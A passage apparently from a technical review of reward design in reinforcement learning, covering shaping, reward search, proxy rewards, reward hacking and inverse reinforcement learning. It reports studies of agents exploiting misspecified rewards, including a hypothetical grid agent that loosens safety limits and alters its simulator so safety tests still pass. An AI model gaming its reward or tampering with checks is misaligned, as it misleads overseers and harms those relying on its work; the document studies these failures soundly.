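No potential could have achieved this. The cancellation in the proof by Ng and colleagues works for any transition probabilities, including the wrong ones in the bird's model. A bird that plans without a depth limit would therefore make the same bad plans with any potential. The designer had to use a reward with a different optimum to change the bird's behaviour.

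Each reward also worked well in the other world, probably because both penalised the same weakness in the same kind of agent. This is encouraging, but the worlds were small and similar.

A better reward helps moderately limited agents most, because an agent must be able to make use of it. In the planning-depth experiment, a bird that could not plan moved randomly under every reward. For birds that could plan a few steps ahead, a good reward sometimes helped as much as two or more extra steps of planning.

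### Improving the reward by gradient

Trying 54,000 rewards one by one is possible only in a tiny simulation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, the agent instead improves its reward during a single lifetime. A planning algorithm converts a reward into behaviour, so the numbers that define the reward can serve as the parameters of the policy, and the agent can adjust them in the direction that raises the true return.

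Computing this direction requires knowing how the true return changes with the agent's action probabilities and how those probabilities change with the reward. Standard methods estimate the first from experience. The planner computes the second by repeating its calculation with the gradients of the rewards in place of the rewards. The agent has to choose its actions with some randomness, so that a small change in the reward shifts the probabilities slightly instead of abruptly switching the agent to another action.

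For example, suppose a corridor agent considers only the reward for its next step, and its training reward is an adjustable bonus θ for moving right. At first θ is 0, so the agent moves right with probability 0.5. The algorithm keeps a running record. At each step, it multiplies the record by 0.9, then adds 0.5 if the agent moved right or subtracts 0.5 if it moved left. After a direct walk from A to Goal, the record is 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. The algorithm multiplies this by the true reward of 1 and a learning rate of, say, 0.1, then adds the result to θ, raising it to about 0.136. On the next walk, the agent moves right with probability 0.534.

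Sorg and colleagues tested the method on birds that planned between zero and six steps ahead and started with the true reward. The worm was never more than six steps away, so the bird that planned six steps ahead gained nothing from adjusting its reward. Birds that planned fewer steps ahead collected more worms when they adjusted their reward than when they kept the true one. With a separate adjustable number for every observation and action, all the birds approached the best possible result. A more compact reward, based on how recently the bird had visited a place or tried an action there, learned faster for birds that planned three to five steps ahead but fell short for those that planned fewer.

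The method even worked when the birds planned with a false map that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, but all the birds eventually reached the optimum. Sorg and colleagues also proved that a reward with enough adjustable numbers can be set to compensate for any error in the planner's model. Such a reward corrects for one particular planner, so a designer should not read it as a description of the task.

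Another weakness of the method is that it learns nothing while the true reward is 0, because each adjustment is proportional to the true reward at that step. A search over whole lifetimes avoids this problem. In the world with empty boxes, the method would have received no signal to encourage practice during the first 10,000 steps.

### Learning how much weight to give a hint

A designer may already have a hint F and only need to decide how strongly to apply it. The agent then trains on R + wF, and the outer loop adjusts the weight w to maximise the return from R alone. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation because one optimisation problem contains another.

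In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 for each step towards Goal made the agent pace forever. If the bonus is multiplied by a weight of up to about 0.53, an agent that plans without limit still does best by walking to Goal, and the true return is 0.81. At any higher weight, pacing is optimal and the true return drops to 0. The true return is flat on both sides of this drop, so a gradient method has no direction to follow. Some randomness in the agent's choices smooths out the drop.

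The weight can also vary with the state and action. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) learned such weights and found that the method could use helpful shaping rewards, ignore harmful ones, and sometimes make harmful ones useful by changing their sign. Forbes and colleagues describe a related method, EIPO, that automatically adjusts the scale of an exploration bonus.

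Training an agent to completion for every new weight would be slow. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* extends the gradient approach from planners to agents that learn a policy directly. The agent first takes one learning step on the sum of the true reward and a learned reward. The outer loop then calculates how changing the learned reward would have altered that step and the resulting true return. This requires much less computation, but ignores any effects beyond that step. The method improved results in most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study.

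Whether these methods are worth using depends partly on how much computation the search takes. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the earlier findings "weak mitigation" because they show that a better reward exists for a limited agent but leave out the computation needed to find it. A designer could have spent that computation on deeper planning or longer training instead. A search that takes a lot of computation is easier to justify when many agents will use the resulting reward.

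### Reward programs written by language models

All of these searches require someone to choose which features a reward can contain. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to make that choice. GPT-4 was given a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code, without the existing reward, and wrote new reward functions as programs.

In each round, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate programs. The researchers trained an agent on each one and scored the agent with a separate measure of success at the task. GPT-4 then received the best program and a summary of how the task score and each part of the reward had changed during training, and it wrote 16 more. If one part of the reward had barely changed, the model could rescale or replace it. A search ran for five rounds, or 80 candidates, far fewer than the 54,000 in the box experiment.

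On 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, the resulting rewards beat those written by human experts 83 per cent of the time, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The experts were the researchers who designed the tasks, and the comparison favoured them in one respect, because the training settings had been tuned for their rewards. But Eureka could try dozens of programs and keep the best, so the result measures GPT-4 combined with a search and doesn't show that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert on the first attempt.

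Bahrpeyma lists methods driven by language models as one of twelve families of adaptive reward methods. Eureka uses a language model to propose candidate rewards, then selects among them by task score. Whether the agent does the intended task therefore depends on a measure of success that someone must supply from outside the search.

### How people search

Most designers do this search by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92 per cent of the 24 expert practitioners they surveyed had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then observed 30 other people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, working on a version of the hungry and thirsty task. Each participant had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination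 of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The ten whose agents collected the most true reward would receive a 10-dollar bonus.

The true reward was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and all the available algorithms could learn from it directly. Still, 97 per cent of participants added hints for the agent. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53 per cent submitted one that failed to specify the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranks the four conditions sensibly, but an agent that maximises the total stays at the water and drinks forever. Most participants had judged how good each condition was by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

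Booth and colleagues tested whether people had fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm by retraining agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant's final choice as overfitted if one of that person's earlier rewards did much better with at least one of the three. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68 per cent). The criterion is fairly easy to meet because one algorithm is enough, so the exact percentage matters less than the finding that people often discarded rewards that would have worked better with another algorithm.

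The researchers found stronger evidence of the same problem in computer experiments. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents performed on the true task, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. With a smaller set of 107 rewards, correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

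Because such a search picks out extreme cases, luck can exaggerate its results. One of those 107 rewards first stood out because an algorithm called DDQN averaged a score of 232,055 with it, while another called A2C averaged 107. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but smaller than it first appeared.

A training reward that works well for one learner tends to suit others less well, perhaps because it compensates for that learner's particular limits. Booth and colleagues recommend that designers define two rewards, one to specify the task and one to be adjusted as a setting of the learning algorithm. Algorithms should then be compared by their scores on the first reward, with each allowed its own version of the second.

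### When the outer score is a proxy

Booth and colleagues chose a task with an exact measure of success, but they note that such a measure is often hard to specify. If the score used to compare training rewards is only a proxy, the search favours the rewards that best exploit the score's errors.

Suppose the designer of the corridor counts arrivals at Goal with a sensor that also goes off by mistake when the agent enters C. An agent that walks directly to Goal sets it off twice. In a run of 20 steps, an agent that walks to C and then paces between B and C sets it off ten times. The outer loop therefore prefers the training reward that makes the agent pace, although the agent never reaches Goal. More test runs would remove errors due to chance, but they would not correct the ranking. A larger set of candidates makes the problem worse because it is more likely to include a reward that leads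 the agent to the faulty sensor.

The Eureka study includes a milder case, in which the task score for a simulated humanoid was its running speed. The search produced a fast runner. When a person instead guided the search with written comments on the robot's gait, the resulting runner was slower, but most people who compared the two preferred it, so speed was only part of what they wanted.

DeepMind (2020) attributes such loopholes to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The same applies to the outer loop, where a better search will find a loophole in the score more reliably. The designer can detect the problem only with evidence other than that score, such as observations of the agent's behavior or a second measure of success.

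## Why shaping cannot repair a wrong reward

Searching for a training reward can magnify an error in the score that guides the search. Potential-based shaping preserves an error in the base reward without magnifying it, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged for any base reward, even a wrong one.

Suppose the written reward for the corridor also mistakenly gives 0.2 for every step that ends in A. An agent that stays at A by moving left then gets a return of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.00, while walking to Goal is still worth 0.81. The mistake affects the whole corridor. Even at C, where entering Goal is worth 1, going back to A and staying there is worth 0.9 × 2.00 = 1.80.

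Adding the earlier potentials of −3, −2, −1 and 0 raises both values at A by 3, to 5.00 and 3.81. The value of staying at A is still higher by 1.19, and no other potential would change that margin. A good potential would only help the agent learn to stay at A sooner. The designer could cancel the mistake with an extra term of −0.2 for every step that ends in A, but would have to know about the mistake to write that term. The term also doesn't have the potential form, because if it did, the mistake would have been harmless.

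Shaping can even hide the mistake from a designer who tests the reward only on agents that plan at most three steps ahead. With these potentials, an agent that looks one step ahead from A compares 1.2 for moving right with 0.5 for moving left, so it walks to Goal, as do agents that look two or three steps ahead. An agent that looks four steps ahead finds a better plan, which is to stay at A for one step and then walk, for a total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.81 = 3.93. But after staying for one step it plans again and chooses to stay again, so it never leaves.

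### Hackable and unhackable pairs

An agent can score well on a proxy reward while doing badly by the true reward, a failure called reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when two rewards leave no room for it. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two rewards. The pair is hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

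J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one while lowering the return under the other. In the corridor, the true and written rewards form a hackable pair, because walking to Goal has the higher true return and staying at A has the higher written return. The pair stays hackable whatever potential the designer adds.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the written reward gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because a combination with a higher written score never has a lower true score. If the written reward covers only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets a higher written score than cleaning the other two rooms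 (1 versus 0) but a lower true score (1 versus 2).

A proxy that was safe for this robot can become unsafe if the robot acts at random. Suppose the written reward covers only the attic and bedroom, and the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. If it instead cleans the kitchen with probability 0.7 and the attic with probability 0.4, the expected true reward rises from 1.5 to 1.6, while the expected written reward falls from 1.0 to 0.9. An agent that made the opposite change would raise its expected written reward but leave the house dirtier on average.

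Skalse and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in every environment if the set of policies contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of the discounted shares of time it spends on each action in each state (its occupancy measure), with the rewards as weights. Except in these two cases, some small change in the shares raises one return and lowers the other.

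Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or adding a potential-based shaping term to it preserves the ranking of policies, so the resulting proxies pass the test. But a designer must know the true reward to construct either proxy.

The problem remains even among policies that score well on the proxy. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen scores 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it instead cleans the attic with probability 0.99 and the kitchen with probability 0.5, its proxy score drops to 1.99 and its true score rises to 2.49. The theorem also covers nearly deterministic policies, such as those of an agent that explores only occasionally.

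For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues showed that every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their proof, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward either ranks the policies in one of two opposite orders or gives them all the same return, so no such partner exists.

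This result is of little practical use to a designer who doesn't know the true reward. The proof starts from the given reward and gradually changes it towards one that reverses a comparison between policies, stopping when two policies tie, so the designer would need the true reward to follow this procedure. Learning algorithms also usually adjust action probabilities continuously, so the theorem for broad sets applies to them.

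### Is the definition too strict?

A hackable pair can be harmless in practice. If the mistaken bonus at A were 0.05 instead of 0.2, staying at A would be worth 0.50 under the written reward, and an agent that maximises that reward would still walk to Goal. The pair would still be hackable, because the two rewards rank some other policies in opposite orders. Pacing between B and C for ten steps before entering Goal earns 0.28 under both rewards, so it is worse than staying at A under the written reward but better under the true one, where staying at A earns 0. The definition counts this reversal even though a competent learner would end up with neither policy.

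Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so there is no need to worry that such a policy would have a low proxy score and enormous true value. They chose the strict definition because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through.

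In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) go further and reject the definition as a description of useful proxies, because hardly any real proxy could meet it. They require only that a proxy correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, which is a known policy used as a baseline. They count reward hacking only when optimising the proxy gives a worse true return than the reference policy does. In the corridor, if the reference policy sometimes reaches Goal, the bonus of 0.2 would lead to hacking and the bonus of 0.05 would be harmless.

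This objection seems right in practice. A designer wants to know whether the trained agent will do worse than the available alternative, and a reversed pair somewhere doesn't settle that. But the theorem does show that a proxy isn't safe just because it simplifies the true reward. Its safety depends on which policies the agent can find.

### What agents do with imperfect proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* with nine proxies in four simulators: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the first three tasks and added a small grid world from Leike and colleagues (2017) in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table describes the tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues used them.

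| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Agent trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: control a few autonomous cars among human drivers | Short total commute time | High average speed | Stops its cars on the slip road so that they never merge |
| Pandemic: set the level of restrictions | Balance of health, economic and political costs | The same without political costs | Keeps strict lockdowns even when infections are low |
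| Glucose: choose insulin doses | Patient's health | Mainly low treatment cost | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
| Tomatoes: water plants in a grid | Number of plants watered | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all plants look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and leaves plants dry |

The traffic agent shows how a sensible measure such as average speed can fail. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. But cars on the motorway slow down to let others merge, and they greatly outnumber the cars on the slip road. Stopping the merging cars therefore raises the average speed, even though the people in them never arrive.

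Laidlaw and colleagues compared agents trained on the proxy against both a reference policy and agents trained directly on the true reward. For traffic, the reference policy was a standard model of human driving. The table gives scores on the true reward, where higher is better. Scores for trained agents are medians of five runs.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
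|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

Each proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but in every task, optimising the proxy led to worse results than leaving the reference policy unchanged.

### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues asked in 2022 whether more capable agents exploit a proxy more. They mainly varied the number of parameters in the neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. For five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned lower true rewards. In four of those cases the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size, as the agent's behaviour changed. In the merging task, small networks let the car join the motorway and larger ones stopped it. A designer who extrapolated from the small networks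 would have had no warning of the change, just as testing agents that look three steps ahead in the corridor would not reveal what happens at four.

The kind of error seems to have mattered. As networks grew, true reward fell with only one of the four proxies that gave the right considerations the wrong weights, but with four of the five that used a different measure or monitored only part of the road. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a missing consideration is more dangerous than a slightly wrong weight.

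Larger networks did not always earn less true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. More capable agents flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points. Pan and colleagues also used networks that are tiny by current standards. The policy they chose as trustworthy in one merging task had a single hidden layer of four units, so the thresholds they found do not directly apply to large models.

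Later experiments had mixed results on whether further optimisation does harm. Laidlaw and colleagues varied how closely the agent had to stay to the reference policy, not how capable it was. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) corrected the proxies and then trained agents on them for longer than usual. True performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but it eventually declined in the glucose task. More optimisation is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does harm when the reward still contains an error that the agent can find.

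### Testing with a hidden true reward

In all of these experiments, the researchers write a true reward, hide it from the agent, train the agent on a proxy, and then score the agent with the hidden reward. This method isn't available outside the laboratory, and a designer who did have a program for the true reward would simply train on it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues even generated the human feedback in their experiments from the hidden reward, because collecting enough judgements from experts would have cost too much.

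The glucose task shows that experimenters choose which reward to call "true". Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who cannot afford much treatment, so their true reward was low expected cost and their proxy was low medical risk. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits it avoided. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used health as the true reward and based the proxy mainly on cost. Both versions show that an agent can sacrifice whatever the proxy omits or underweights, but they cannot establish which reward a real patient would choose.

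A hidden reward can itself be a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model on a small reward model (a network that predicts human preferences) and used a larger reward model as the true reward, so a good score on that test is only as reliable as the larger model. They found that an agent could exploit the larger model too with enough optimisation, so they didn't train directly on it for comparison.

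Pan and colleagues also tested whether a designer could detect bad policies without the true reward. They used simple detectors that compared each policy's actions with those of one trusted policy and flagged suspicious differences. They measured how often a detector rated a random bad policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One detector scored 88.9 per cent in a traffic task but only 45.2 per cent in the pandemic task. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five tasks, and the researchers needed the true reward to calculate these scores.

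### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who discovers a bad outcome can usually change the reward to rule it out. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent can fail in too many ways for the designer to exclude them all in advance. In their example, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

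In the paper's model, an outcome is a complete course of events, and the true reward gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer chooses a proxy reward without knowing which outcomes will be attainable. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are "consequentialist", meaning they depend on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

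Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An untrained humanoid robot knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and lies there. V₀ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen in such ignorance. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward is far more dangerous, because it may competently rearrange the whole world to no purpose. In this second case, the best expected true reward is V̄ and the standard deviation of the true reward is σ̄. They focus on cases where V̄ and σ̄ are both close to 0 and V₀ is much higher. An agent's performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀.

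Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach this threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D(a ‖ b) measures how far apart the probabilities a and b are, and equals a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

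A simple case, close to the one used to explain the result, shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, with a true reward of 1, and all others have a true reward of 0. The outcomes fall into a thousand groups, and only one group, unknown to the designer, will be attainable. For the agent to end up safe half the time, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in half of the groups. With V† = 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, D is about 4 bits, so the proxy needs at least 4,000 bits. If p were one in a billion, it would need 4 billion bits. A human choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so supplying that much information would take at least 4 billion comparisons.

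### Testing the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a nearly identical blackout. In real preferences, similar outcomes tend to have similar rewards, and every learned reward model relies on this regularity. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. They argue that the bound remains large because similar outcomes should be attainable in the same circumstances.

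That argument fails for some important groups. What exactly happens while an agent stays switched off depends on the circumstances, but staying off is nearly always possible. If those outcomes are about equally good, they form a group with p close to 1, and the bound in the example falls from 4,000 bits to 4. The size of the bound therefore depends heavily on how outcomes are grouped. This doesn't solve the designer's problem, because a reward for staying off would be safe but wouldn't get the agent to do anything useful.

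Marklund and colleagues also suggest that describing one outcome for the grid software might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to identify a safe one, however detailed it is. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare, which the theorem doesn't establish.

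The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is desirable, and that the designer never revises the proxy. In practice, designers know a good deal about the environment, watch what the agent does and correct the reward. Marklund and colleagues agree that such corrections would reduce the burden, but leave analysing them to future work. They also note that developers usually train a system for a limited time and then freeze it, so the deployed system isn't explicitly maximising any reward. It is therefore hard to derive a prediction about actual products from their claim that the results apply to objectives from all modern industrial pipelines.

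The result depends just as much on the agent's complete knowledge of the environment. In a further theorem, Marklund and colleagues penalise the agent for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They show that some proxy and some strength of optimisation then give a better expected true reward than V₀, however few bits the designer can communicate. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality. The theorem doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be.

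## How much of the true reward evidence can determine

A designer who cannot write down the true reward may still get evidence about it, for example by watching a person do the task or asking which of two attempts was better. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. Many rewards usually fit the same evidence, however much of it there is, so the designer has to decide what would count as recovering the true one.

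Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise. They treat a kind of evidence as a function f, which takes a reward and returns everything an observer would see with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), this evidence can never separate R₁ from R₂. The changes to a reward that leave f(R) the same are the invariances of the evidence, and they describe exactly what it leaves undetermined. Now let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The evidence is sufficient for that purpose if

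f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The designer can then use any reward that fits.

### A world with two places

Suppose an agent can be in one of two places, X and Y. At each step it stays or moves to the other place, runs never end, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in Y. The table compares this reward with three alternatives: a shaped version with a potential of 0 at X and 2 at Y, a doubled version, and a version that also penalises leaving Y.

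| Step | True | Shaped | Doubled | Harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in Y | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 0 | −5 |

An optimal agent goes to Y and stays there under all four rewards, so an observer cannot use optimal behaviour to tell which reward is the true one. Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. The observer can therefore assign any value to each state, make the inferior actions worse by any amount, and still have a reward that fits the behaviour.

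People who make mistakes reveal more about their reward. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's optimal value and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1, a person with the true reward chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time in both places. With the doubled reward this rises to 88 per cent, and with the harsher reward the person stays in Y 99.8 per cent of the time. The shaped reward again gives 73 per cent in both places, so the observer can't rule it out. An observer who doesn't know β can't rule out the doubled reward either, because doubling the reward and halving β doesn't change behaviour.

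The behaviour cannot determine the shaping, because the world has four rewards and the behaviour supplies only two numbers, the probability of moving in each place. The two numbers left free are the potentials of X and Y. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding formula for a closely related model of noisy behaviour. The observer picks any number ν for each state and time, with ν equal to 0 at the end. Taking the logarithm of an action's probability, adding ν for the current state and subtracting the discounted expected ν of the next state then gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly. Economists who study repeated choices found the same limit earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result partly to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

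### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Comparisons are the other common kind of evidence. A person sees two runs and picks the one that seems better. In the usual model, a wrong choice is more likely when the two returns are closer. The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited evidence from one environment.

| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | Scale, potential shaping, and how much worse the other actions are |
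| Noisily optimal behaviour, β known | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, β known | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of complete runs | At least the same, and scale |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs, β known | Nothing about steps that can occur |

Comparing complete runs from the same start cannot detect shaping, because shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from both returns. If the person also compares runs that start in X with runs that start in Y, only potentials that are equal in X and Y remain possible. In this world, those potentials add a constant to every reward. For example, a potential of −10 everywhere adds 1 to each step. Comparing fragments also determines the constant, because the person can compare a single step with no step, and the odds of preferring the step determine its reward.

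Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the error rate over many repetitions shows how much better one run is than another, while an error-free choice shows only which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited repetition, so it is unlikely to carry over in full to real answers.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes adding a constant to the reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, as unproblematic. For adding a constant, this holds if runs never end. In the corridor, however, adding 0.2 to every step changes the optimal policy, because pacing becomes worth 2.00 and walking to Goal only 1.35.

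Evidence from one environment cannot determine the reward for steps that are impossible there. Nobody in the corridor can jump from A straight to Goal, so an inferred reward could give that jump −1,000 and still fit the evidence. Behaviour is also weak evidence about the reward in places that people avoid. An optimal walker who starts at B never visits A, so any reward at A fits unless it would make a detour there worthwhile. If an action's outcome is random, behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible outcomes, not on how the reward is divided among them.

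### Using the inferred reward in another environment

Shaping that remains in an inferred reward is harmless if the agent uses the reward in the same environment, because the optimal policies are the same. It can be harmful if the dynamics (the rules that determine where each action leads) change.

Suppose an observer of the corridor infers a reward for pressing buttons. Pressing "right" earns 0 everywhere, and pressing "left" earns −0.081 at A, −0.171 at B and −0.19 at C. This is the true reward shaped with the optimal values as potentials, so it fits an optimal agent's behavior perfectly. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that each button moves the agent the other way. Under the true reward, the agent would press "left" three times and reach Goal. Under the inferred reward, those presses earn a discounted total of −0.39, while pressing "right" forever earns 0 and leaves the agent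 at A.

The shaping theorem holds for any dynamics, but only if the shaping reward depends on where the agent actually arrives. The inferred reward for each button is instead based on where that button used to lead, so the theorem doesn't cover it in the new environment. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) identifies this dependence on the old dynamics as the reason that inferred rewards often fail in new environments.

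Their remedy is to let the inferred reward depend only on the current state. They train a classifier to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's, and train the agent to fool it. The classifier uses a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

in which h can absorb the shaping, and the designer keeps only g. Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour equals the true one up to a constant. They also prove the converse, that only a state-only reward can give the right behaviour under all dynamics.

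The proof requires all states to be linked, either directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The corridor meets this condition because an agent that moves left at A stays at A. If the agent had to change places on every step, the places would fall into two alternating groups, and an observer could add suitable amounts to the rewards of each group without changing the agent's behaviour.

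In one test, Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the state-only reward inferred from the first robot scored 130, averaged over five runs. An agent that copied the original policy scored −59, and one trained on the true reward scored 316. The inferred reward was useful but fell well short of the true one. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the dynamics don't change. On one such running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840. Demonstrations cannot show whether the true reward ignores actions, so the designer has to assume that it does.

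Without such a restriction, no guarantee is possible. If the button for moving from X to Y always works, nobody sees a failed attempt, so any reward for failing is consistent with the observed behaviour. In a new environment where the button sometimes fails, that arbitrary reward affects every decision to press it. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics differ, for any expected value one chooses, some reward fits all the old behaviour and has that expected value in the new environment.

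### Goals and planning errors

So far we have made the large assumption that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that the student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes rational planning might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline.

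Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward from it. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can output that policy regardless of the reward. The table lists four explanations of a person who walks directly to Goal by pressing "right" at every place.

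| Reward | Planner | What an assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for reaching Goal | Chooses the best plan | Help the person reach Goal |
| 0 for everything | Presses "right" whatever the reward | Nothing matters to the person |
| 1 for each press of "right" | Maximises the next reward | Keep pressing "right" |
| −1 for reaching Goal | Chooses the worst plan | Keep the person away from Goal |

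More observation doesn't help, because each explanation already predicts the policy perfectly. More environments don't generally help either, because in every environment a planner that always chooses the worst plan for the negated reward behaves just like a good planner with the true reward.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle which one is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward yields the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy. The second and third explanations add only a few instructions to that shortest description of the policy, so they are among the simplest available. The fourth differs from the first by two minus signs, so those two are almost equally simple.

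They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify, for instance, how strongly each bias affects each decision. As evidence, they cite disagreement between people and cultures about what is rational. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and their result assumes one in which operations such as negation are short. But the problem of the negated reward doesn't depend on the conjecture and arises in any ordinary language.

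The argument rules out inferring a reward from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not with further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and that these judgments often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

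### Assumptions about the person

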